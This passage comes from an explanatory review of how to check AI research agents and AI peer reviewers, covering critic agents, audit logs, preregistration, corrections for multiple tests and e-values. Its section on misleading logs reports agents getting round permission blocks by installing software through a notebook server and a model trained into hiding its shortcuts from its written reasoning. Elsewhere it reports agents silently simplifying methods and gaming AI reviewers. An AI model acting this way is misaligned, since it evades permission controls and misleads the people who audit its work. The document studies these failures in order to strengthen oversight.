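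AI reviewers are also easy to fool, as Ananya reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (*Science News*, July 2026). Baumann and colleagues tested one method, which they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source text and its AI review, then had it rewrite the paper without new experiments or human supervision. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Conferences forbid hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a paper, but laundering breaks no current rule because authors may use AI to improve their prose.

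The effect of automated rewriting on review scores depends on the set-up. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers under some conditions, but had no significant effect with a prompt based on the one Baumann and colleagues used. It also reports that AI scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores did with each other. That is a modest standard, because human reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

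Some evidence also favours AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues cite a large survey at AAAI 2026, a conference that supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. An AI reviewer may therefore be useful as an extra reader that points out possible mistakes, even if its score is a poor basis for accepting a paper.

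### Critics that watch the agent work

Developers don't have to wait for a conference to find errors. Many use a critic agent, a second agent whose job is to look for faults in the first one's work. Goodfire uses three kinds:

| Critic | When it works | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc critic | After the run | Reads the output and lists errors, flaws in the method and other limitations |
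| Critic in the loop | During the run | Watches for attempts to cut corners and intervenes |
| Critic copilot | Alongside the session | Lets a researcher discuss the first agent's transcript with a different model |

A critic that works after the run can still correct the report, but by then the agent may have spent days on invented data. A critic in the loop can stop the agent at the first synthetic dataset, though it has to judge each step before seeing where that step leads. Using a different model as the critic reduces the risk that both agents make the same mistake. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 read a transcript from Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in Sonnet's experiment code. Goodfire gives examples of successes but doesn't report how often its critics miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

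Agon is built around pairs of agents in which a critic checks the other agent's work. Each critic starts without the other agent's conversation history and, where possible, runs on a different model. Sun and colleagues still list 22 ways in which the system fails. They class ten of these as invisible, meaning that only a human scientist can notice the problem and no agent in the system can. This classification is their judgement from using the system, not a measured detection rate. In one robotics project, the robot never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completing normally. Videos from such experiments showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, and the agents accepted them as normal evidence.

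Different models can share a blind spot like this because they learned from similar data, and none of them may know what a normal result looks like. Some faults are also missed because no agent's role covers them. When Agon's coding agent hit an obstacle, it sometimes simplified the method without telling the agent that had planned the experiment. The results were real, but they came from a different experiment than the one planned, and an agent could discover this only by comparing the code with the plan.

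The agent that receives the criticism can fail too. In one case a reviewer that had read only the abstract of an existing paper wrongly claimed that the paper already covered Agon's idea. The agent refining the idea changed it to avoid the supposed conflict without checking the claim, and after several such rounds only a safe and uninteresting benchmark proposal remained. Sun and colleagues call this obedient refinement, in which the agent treats criticism as an instruction instead of a claim to verify. It makes a critic's false alarms more harmful, because the agent may abandon a sound finding. This would be especially likely with a critic like the model that Balani and Panda told to be brutally critical, which rejected a real effect 97% of the time.

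Repeated criticism can also teach an agent to satisfy the critic without improving the science. During Agon's development, one draft earned high scores from AI reviewers built on several companies' models, although human readers found its abstract absurd from the first sentence. In response, Sun and colleagues added auditors that check whether a paper still reads like human scientific writing. These auditors may improve the prose, but they don't test whether the findings are true.

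A critic is more reliable when it can run the code, as the agent editor could in the community of 936 agents, because a fault in the data or the program then shows up in the output, however persuasive the text is.

### How a log can mislead

A log usually contains the agent's written reasoning about what it is doing and why, along with the commands, files, error messages and scores that ordinary software records. The reasoning is easier to distort than the software's records, though an auditor might find it more useful because the agent may openly write that it is about to take a shortcut.

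*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the training rewards both equally. An auditor who counted only the admissions would have thought the model had greatly improved. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

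The accident shows that a log can look clean because the model was trained not to admit things. It happened during the training of a general model, so it doesn't show how often research agents leave their shortcuts out of their logs. An agent's reasoning can also be misleading without that training, as it was when GPT-6-Luna explained its extra regressions to Gunsilius and colleagues.

The software's record is harder to distort than the agent's own account, because it includes commands the agent doesn't mention. But this holds only if the record covers everything the agent can do and the agent can't alter it. Goodfire saw agents try to install software through their normal command line, get blocked by permissions, and then install it through a notebook server. A log of the command line alone would have shown only the failed attempt.

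Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. Agon scattered its files over several servers and folders without a central index, and some of its analyses mixed data from different versions of an experiment, producing numbers that were consistent with one another but wrong. An auditor with every file might still not have known which ones belonged to the reported result.

### Should journals require the logs?

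Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code with every paper from an AI scientist system and actively audit them. They also want developers to document every step in the logs and release them. Their own audit is the main evidence for the proposal. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an agent can't be an author because it can't bear moral responsibility for its work, so the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the research. This ethical argument also supports the proposal, because scientists can hardly answer questions about discarded runs if nobody kept a record of them.

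One objection is that the rule asks more of AI agents than of people, whose papers also hide how the work was done. Tregoning (2026) argues in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* that the formal structure of papers suggests a planned, linear process instead of the messy one scientists follow. But an agent's software can automatically save a full record of its work, while a person can't hand over a full record of months of thinking and false starts. A missing record also matters more for agents because they can try far more analyses than a person in the same time.

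A more practical difficulty is the computing time that reruns need. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the benchmark behind those 135 papers used nearly 2,000 hours of computing time, or about 15 hours per paper. If most of that went into the experiments, rerunning all of them would take a lot of computing. Reading the logs and code takes much less, and the auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues did only that. A journal could reserve reruns for papers where the reading raises a specific doubt.

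The volume of material is harder to deal with. Goodfire already finds that human checking limits how many experiments its agents can usefully run. The 936 agents' manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are all public, as Maier notes, but no person could read them all. Journals could audit a random sample of papers. If a journal audited one paper in ten and found 78.3% of the faults in those papers, a group that submitted 20 faulty papers would have about an 80% chance of being caught at least once. Random audits would therefore be much better at deterring people who submit many papers than at protecting readers of any one paper.

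Logs can also contain things that a lab isn't free to share, such as patients' records, a company's code or ideas for the next paper. A journal could keep submitted logs confidential, as it does with manuscripts under review. Alternatively, the audit could run on the lab's own computers and send only its findings to the journal. This protects the data better, but readers have to trust an audit whose evidence they can't see.

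Enforcement depends partly on honesty. Luo and colleagues warn that dishonest researchers now have an incentive to submit AI-generated papers under their own names. A rule that covers only declared AI papers would give them another. Some people do break rules on AI use. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, put watermarks in its PDFs to detect reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. An equally simple check for undeclared AI experiments would be hard to design, because the experiments take place before submission.

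A mandate could also make the logs less informative. If journals rejected papers because of what agents wrote in their reasoning, and developers trained new agents to get papers accepted, the agents could learn to leave out incriminating remarks, an effect similar to that of Google's accidental penalty. Reviewers could reduce this risk by basing their decisions on the commands, code and outputs. They could still read the reasoning for clues, but would not count an admission against the author.

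Authors can still choose which log to submit. Yamada and colleagues disclosed that they had submitted the best of several manuscripts for each idea, but an author who didn't disclose this could submit a complete and accurate log of the best run, and an auditor would find nothing missing. Developers could make this harder by having their software register every run with an outside party when it starts, so that a journal could ask about the runs that weren't submitted. An author could avoid the register by using software that didn't report to it.

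## Fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in advance

Auditing an agent's logs can reveal discarded runs only after the agent has made its choices. Preregistration is meant to prevent p-hacking by fixing those choices before anyone sees the data. It was psychology's main remedy for p-hacking, so there is some evidence on how well it works for human researchers.

### What it did for human researchers

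The strictest version is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the hypothesis and methods before the researchers collect any data and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. *Cortex* was the first journal to accept them, in 2013, according to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

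That gap is much too large to be chance, but it has more than one possible cause. A Registered Report stops authors from adjusting the analysis until it gives a positive result, and it also stops the journal from turning down a null result. The comparison can't separate these effects. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results even if nobody p-hacked.

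With an ordinary preregistration, nobody has to review the plan, and editors see the results before deciding whether to publish. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. These were most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), and either kind of change can move a p-value across the significance threshold.

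*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports vague plans and undisclosed departures from them in a sample of 300 studies. More comprehensive preregistration templates typically produced plans that another researcher could follow.

The philosophical paper *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that the epistemic purpose of preregistration is still unclear after more than half a century. For p-values, at least, the purpose is fairly specific. A detailed plan filed beforehand is evidence that the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. That evidence is weak if the plan is vague or the researchers quietly abandoned it.

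### When the analysis takes minutes

A psychologist who registers a study before recruiting anyone can't already know the result. But an agent working on a public dataset can run fifty analyses, register the best one, and then run it again as if it were new. The p-value would be worthless even though the registration's timestamp is real. If the effect doesn't exist, the registered test will still succeed every time the agent repeats it on the same data, whereas on new data it would pass only 5% of the time. Registration therefore protects readers only if it happens before the agent first looks at the data.

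Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses a related field, behavioural experiments in which language models are the subjects. The economist John Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that such experiments do need preregistration, because they lack the expense that discouraged researchers from searching for a result in human experiments.

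Vaccaro showed how much room researchers have to search for a result by simulating 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt and other settings. A researcher could even pick three models that show the same bias from a larger set and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro's registration template therefore includes questions about how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who answer these questions can hide the search only by lying.

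A plan must also control what the agent does, and written instructions do this poorly. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave an agent a written contract to improve one method of combining 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit only one script, a locked program scored every version, and a log recorded all 661 attempts across three separate searches. After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each search's winning script on them once. The table gives each winner's forecast error relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so a number below 1 means the script did better than the average.

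| Search | Attempts | Error on the data used for searching | Error on later data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three searches appeared to succeed, but the third script did worse than the simple average on later data. The later data cover only 36 quarters, too few for any of the differences to be statistically significant.

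The contract told the agent not to combine the method with others, but the agent drifted towards broader methods in each search, partly because the contract also encouraged "more radical approaches" when progress stalled. The third search stayed closest to the original task, so following the contract more strictly would not necessarily have prevented the failure. The locked scoring program and the single test on later data helped expose the failure more than the instructions helped prevent it.

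Giving an agent a rule may not help much either. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents had to decide which candidates to measure when the measurements were noisy, and then pick the best one. Giving DeepSeek V3.1 the selection rule seemed to improve its final choice by 0.07 on the study's scale, but in a preregistered replication with 120 new seeds, the gain was 0.008, indistinguishable from zero. Agents also don't reliably write their own rules. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code left a decision rule out of nearly half its plans, even under the neutral instruction.

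Putting the rule into software looks more promising. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent that judges whether two versions of a drug act in nearly the same way in the body (bioequivalence). The agent's tools apply the decision rule, and its decision matched the rule's in all 14 simulated cases. That result is still compatible with the agent departing from the rule in up to 19% of cases.

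### When the model produces the data

Registering the statistical analysis is not enough if a language model produces the data. Social scientists now often ask models to label texts, for example as left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) calls it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. Unlike ordinary p-hacking, this changes the data rather than how researchers analyse them, and it can happen by accident or on purpose.

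Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one reached using human or other reference labels. The table shows how often at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion.

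| Wrong conclusion | Share of hypotheses where it was possible |
| --- | --- |
| A significant difference where the reference labels showed none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the reference labels showed one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so these are best-of-many results. With only the seven best models, the first two figures fell to about 70% and 68%. Someone seeking a particular conclusion would therefore usually get it, even with models that a reviewer would consider sensible.

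A researcher who picked one combination without looking at the results would still be wrong, on average, about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the reference labels. With GPT-4o, for instance, the researcher would find a difference in 26% of cases where the reference labels showed none, and would miss or reverse 36% of the differences those labels did show.

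Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the reference conclusion also comes from a significance test. If the reference labels give p = 0.06 and the model's labels give p = 0.04, the result counts as a false positive even though the two sets of labels nearly agree. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold but remained substantial far from it. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones probably label more accurately.

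The style of the prompt, meaning how detailed it was and whether it included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could account for, so no style was reliably safer on average. This is consistent with the other results, because a particular wording can still flip a particular conclusion, and a researcher who tries several wordings needs only one that does.

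Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination in advance and reporting all the results. This doesn't solve the timing problem, because the models are already available and researchers can try them all before registering.

### Registering before the model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

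1. The researcher develops the prompts and the analysis on existing models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They register the exact prompts and settings, the texts to label, the rules for invalid answers, the statistical test, and which future models will qualify.
3. They wait until a company releases a qualifying model.
4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

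The texts already exist when the researcher registers the study, but a model that has not yet been released will label them. A researcher can reword a prompt until today's models give the labels they want, but they can't test it on an unreleased model. The description of qualifying models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient release. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models or if the chosen model gives too many unusable answers.

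Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The true share was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Neither day was systematically lower, so the second should be lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

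On the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

These hacks did not have to be statistically significant. With 100 diary pairs, a labeller tossing a fair coin would score at least 53% about 31% of the time, and significance at the 0.05 level requires 59%. Many of the diary "hacks" may therefore have been noise, which would seldom carry over under any protocol.

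A better test is whether a configuration chosen for its success does better on the next model than other configurations do. On the diary task, 27% of the hacks carried over, while about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold. Choosing a successful configuration therefore gave almost no advantage, which is the protocol's aim. On the review task, 26% carried over, compared with about 12% of all valid combinations that crossed the threshold. Some of the tuning seems to have survived there, although this is based on only six cases.

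Someone trying to defeat the protocol could register the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed under both strategies. When the researchers restricted the test to models from a single company, at least half failed, but some of those samples were very small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, they confirmed it with the next model about as often as with a second measurement using the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

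Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would offer less protection, because the researcher could search for a hack on that model too. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked.

The protocol assumes that successive models make different mistakes and that the researcher has no early access to the next model, which a company's own staff or outside testers might have. It also assumes that nobody secretly files several registrations. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, someone who files five has a 79% chance of getting at least one usable result. Thomas and colleagues note that, of two registries, AsPredicted flags near-duplicates and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

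The biggest limitation for AI research agents is that a new model creates new data only when the model does the labelling. If the data are wage records or telescope measurements, a newer agent will analyse the same numbers as the old one.

### A protocol for a research agent

For those studies, the agent has to confirm its finding on data it hasn't seen. It can explore one part of the data freely, while someone else, such as a journal or a data archive, holds the rest. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a technical version of this separation. The agent's code runs in an environment that doesn't contain the confirmation data, and a fixed program later tests the frozen result. In the paper's tests, generated code could not read the hidden file even when given its exact location.

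Hiding a file doesn't help if the agent can get the same data elsewhere, such as from a standard software library that includes a public benchmark. Shin points out that the model may also remember events from the held-back period. New or private data are safer than a hidden portion of a well-known dataset.

Before anyone releases the confirmation data, the agent should freeze its code, its decision rule and its stopping rule, which sets how much data it will use and how many times it may run the test. If the decision rule is frozen only in prose, the code may apply a different one. *Layered Mutability* (2026) registered a rule that required an effect in both families of models, but its code accepted an effect in any one of four test conditions. All four showed the effect, so the mistake didn't change the result, and the paper discloses it.

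A third party, such as a public registry, should timestamp the plan, because a hash can't show when someone wrote it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) provides a hash of its plan, but the only record of the freeze time is in a private repository.

Afterwards the agent should report every departure from the plan, with its date and the reason. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a study of accounting agents, gives an example of such a record. Its plan set out both possible outcomes of each hypothesis before the first measured run, and a log dates every later interpretation. The paper also labels one late correction as post hoc instead of adding it to the original rule. An agent's software could produce much of this record automatically by comparing the code that ran with the frozen code.

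Preregistration guards against choosing an analysis for its result, but it doesn't catch a bug in the plan itself or a fault in the measurements. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before any paid run and used software to enforce the freeze. One hypothesis was that AI-written software tests find more faults when a second model, from a different company, criticises them. An early analysis supported it with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but the difference came almost entirely from a limit on output length that had cut off the more verbose model's replies. An adversarial review of the finished analysis found the error, and the corrected result was null.

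### From hypothesis to verdict

Suppose a hospital has sent text-message reminders to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and wants to know whether the reminders improve attendance. A data archive gives an agent half the records and keeps the other half.

The agent explores its half by trying 60 combinations of outcome, age group and type of clinic. Its best result is for patients under 30, of whom 78% attended with a reminder and 66% without (200 patients in each group, p = 0.007). If reminders did nothing and the 60 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that small would be about 34%, so the result justifies a proper test but is not yet a finding.

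The agent then registers one hypothesis, that reminders raise attendance among patients under 30, and submits code that compares the two groups once, using every eligible patient in the archive's half. The decision rule has three outcomes:

- If the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, the data support the hypothesis.
- If the whole interval is below 5 points, any benefit is too small to matter to the hospital.
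- In any other case, the result is inconclusive.

An interval from 1 to 4 points would meet both of the first two conditions, so the agent adds to the rule that such a result will count as a real but unimportant benefit.

The archive runs the code. Among the held-back patients, 145 of 200 attended with a reminder (72.5%) and 138 of 200 without one (69%). The difference is 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −5.4 to 12.4, so the verdict is inconclusive. The agent can't announce a discovery, but it also can't report that reminders don't work. Many of the 936 agents made that second mistake with their negative results.

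The archive had also found a few duplicate records, which the plan didn't mention, and removed them before the test. The agent reports this as a departure from the plan and gives the result with the duplicates included, which is also inconclusive. Under the stopping rule, the agent can't keep adding patients until the result becomes significant. It can propose a new study instead, but if the true benefit is 6 points, that study will need about 930 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

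### Room for surprises

Some scientists worry that fixed plans would prevent discoveries, since many important findings began with something nobody was looking for. Vaccaro considers this concern legitimate but replies that preregistration allows exploration and forbids only presenting exploratory results as if they had been predictions. In the hospital example, the agent could follow any pattern it noticed in the first half of the data. Only the confirming step was fixed, and a surprise in the second half could become the hypothesis of another study.

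Plans can also include choices that depend on early results, as long as the researchers write down the rule for making them. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot in which accuracy above 90% would trigger a switch to harder questions from a prepared set. If no single analysis is clearly right, researchers can register a set of analyses and a rule for combining the results.

An agent that holds back half the data while exploring will miss some real effects that it would have noticed in the full dataset. For a rare disease or a single historical event, there may be too few cases to divide and no way to collect more. An agent can still analyse such data, but it should publish what it finds as a hypothesis and say how many analyses it tried.

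## Counting every test and trying to refute the result

Preregistration separates exploring from confirming. This uses up data and suits a single planned test better than an agent that keeps proposing new hypotheses. Other safeguards let the search continue but require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, limit what an agent can learn from the test data, or assign agents to look for flaws in a finding.

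### Corrections need the true number of tests

Sargsyan imagines a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. At the 0.05 threshold, about 100 would look significant even if every one were false. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to fall below 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. But it also makes real effects harder to detect. An effect that would pass the 0.05 threshold 85% of the time would pass the corrected one only about 11% of the time.

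Researchers who can tolerate a few errors often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. The standard method, published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with a threshold of 0.05 × i/2,000. Researchers then report every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. The threshold for the hundredth p-value is 0.0025, a hundred times the Bonferroni threshold. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported findings will be false.

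Both corrections depend on an accurate count of the tests run. Suppose the agent runs 2,000 tests of effects that don't exist but reports only the 20 with the smallest p-values. A reader who applies Bonferroni to those 20 will use a threshold of 0.0025. About five of the 2,000 tests will pass it by chance, and the probability that at least one does is above 99%. The correction then does harm, because a result that passes it looks more trustworthy than an uncorrected one.

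An agent may not know in advance how many tests it will run. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) explains that the classic methods for controlling the false discovery rate need that number. Online versions instead set a threshold for each test as it arrives, but they still have to include every test. Sargsyan therefore built software that updates the count whenever an agent tests a hypothesis through it, and the agent can't run a test without this update. The software still doesn't count informal tests, such as dropping a hypothesis after a glance at a plot.

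### Evidence that an agent can multiply

P-values also lose their guarantee when the decision to stop testing depends on the results, while e-values keep theirs. An e-value is a nonnegative score for the evidence against the claim that there is no effect, and its average is at most 1 when that claim is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against that claim.

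If the claim is true, the bet pays back at most $1 on average, so the chance that it pays $20 or more is at most 5%. If the gambler stakes the whole payout on a second test, then a third, the running total is the product of the e-values. No bet in the series is favourable, so choosing when to stop can't raise the average above $1 either. A gambler who plans to stop at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting there. In the same way, a researcher who rejects the claim only if the product reaches 20 can check it after every test and stop at any point, and the false-positive rate stays at or below 5%. Checking and stopping this way raised the rate to 22% in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues.

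One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = 0.5/√p

When there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this formula is exactly 1. Suppose an agent tests a hypothesis on three separate datasets:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 11.4 |

Two of the three results are significant, but the product is well below 20. A fourth test with a p-value of 0.08 would raise it to just above 20, although that result wouldn't be significant by itself.

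Letting the agent stop at any time means requiring stronger evidence. If the agent had committed to exactly three independent tests, the older Fisher's method would have combined them into a p-value of about 0.006. With the e-value formula, a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one still has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything the agent has already seen. Independent datasets meet this condition, and so does a test designed in light of earlier results, as long as it uses new data. Three analyses of the same dataset do not meet it. An agent that ran the first test three times would get 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 from one piece of evidence. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value however they depend on each other. The three copies average 5, and the three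 tests in the table would average 2.8. But the agent has to include every analysis it ran, because leaving out the low scores would be selective reporting.

Observations within a single test can also depend on each other. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated systems that compare a new model with their current best and adopt it if the e-value is high enough. When observations came in closely related clusters but the test treated each observation as independent, the e-value crossed the threshold in 72.8% of the cases where there was no real improvement. Combining each cluster into one observation reduced this to 1.3%.

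### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of agents built around this arithmetic. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute hypotheses because they can't prove them. An earlier system, described in *AIGS* (2024), had an agent that challenged findings by repeating experiments with one factor changed, and POPPER added control of the error rate.

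Given a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", one agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the gene has no such role. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not their contents, so the data can't influence its choice of test. A second model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value and multiplies into the total. The system stops when the total passes a threshold or when it has run the maximum number of tests.

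For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. This final total implies that the system treated the failed third test as a p-value of 1, a cautious choice.

The system's name is slightly misleading. Like ordinary significance tests, its tests can refute only the claim that there is no effect. Rejecting that claim counts in favour of the hypothesis, while repeatedly failing to reject it leaves the hypothesis unvalidated but doesn't refute it.

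Huang and colleagues set a target false-positive rate of 10%. They measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys any real relationship. They measured power, the share of true hypotheses the system validated, on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of gene hypotheses.

| Method | False positives, published hypotheses | False positives, two gene sets | Power, published hypotheses | Power, two gene sets |
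| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7%, 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| One agent that reasons and writes code | 7.8% | 0%, 0% | 38.3% | 1.0%, 2.0% |

The relevance check mattered about as much as the statistics. Without it, the system sometimes rejected a claim unrelated to the hypothesis and counted the rejection as support. The choice of model mattered even more. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet; with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives reached 78% on one gene set. The mathematical guarantee assumes that every p-value is valid, and a model that runs the wrong test breaks that assumption.

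Shuffled data are also an easy null test. Real biological data contain many correlations unrelated to the hypothesis, such as those caused by how a laboratory processed its samples, and shuffling removes these too. The false-positive rate for wrong hypotheses could therefore be higher on intact data. The proof also requires that the agents' training was independent of the data, which is hard to ensure with well-known public databases.

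Nine computational biologists each tested two gene hypotheses and did about as well as POPPER. POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many tests. The comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could have missed a large difference. For example, someone with a 10% false-positive rate would make no mistakes on nine false hypotheses 39% of the time.

Huang and colleagues examined 128 of the system's failures and saw no p-hacking. The most common fault was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%), followed by choosing an uninformative test (28.1%). In one false positive, the agent was supposed to test whether variants near a gene affected immune traits linked to interleukin-2. It looked instead at how variants affected the gene's own activity in one type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but provided no evidence about interleukin-2.

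POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. Huang and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis POPPER receives is false, every one it validates will be a false discovery. In Guo's simulations, a system whose candidates were never real improvements still adopted at least one of them 99.9% of the time when it ran 500 successive tests without correcting for the number of tests.

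Guo's remedy is an online correction that gives each test a share of the total error allowance and raises that share after every discovery. With a total allowance of 5%, an initial share of 1% and three earlier discoveries, the next e-value must reach 1/(0.05 × 0.01 × 4) = 500. In 5,000 simulated searches, two versions of this procedure accepted no false improvements, but only 20% and 25% of the real ones.

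### Using test data more than once

New data for every test can be expensive, so some researchers have looked for safe ways to reuse a test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the test data:

1. The analyst, who can do anything with the training data, submits a model or a pattern for checking.
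2. The algorithm compares its score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data.
3. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the result held up.
4. If they disagree, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise, which is also added to the comparison in step 2, limits how much any single test example can affect the answers. This prevents an analyst from detecting individual examples and fitting a model to their quirks.

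Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so that no model could be right more than half the time. When an analyst used the same ordinary test set of 10,000 examples to choose 500 variables and to score the final model, the reported accuracy was above 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed close to the true 50%. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good model when 20 of the variables predicted the label.

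The method's answers can be off by the size of the threshold, which was four percentage points in the experiment. Its guarantee also requires a very large test set. Under the proof's formula, answering 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and room for one overfitted answer, takes about 11 million test examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's constants for practical use. Their experiment worked with far fewer examples, but the guarantee does not cover the settings they used.

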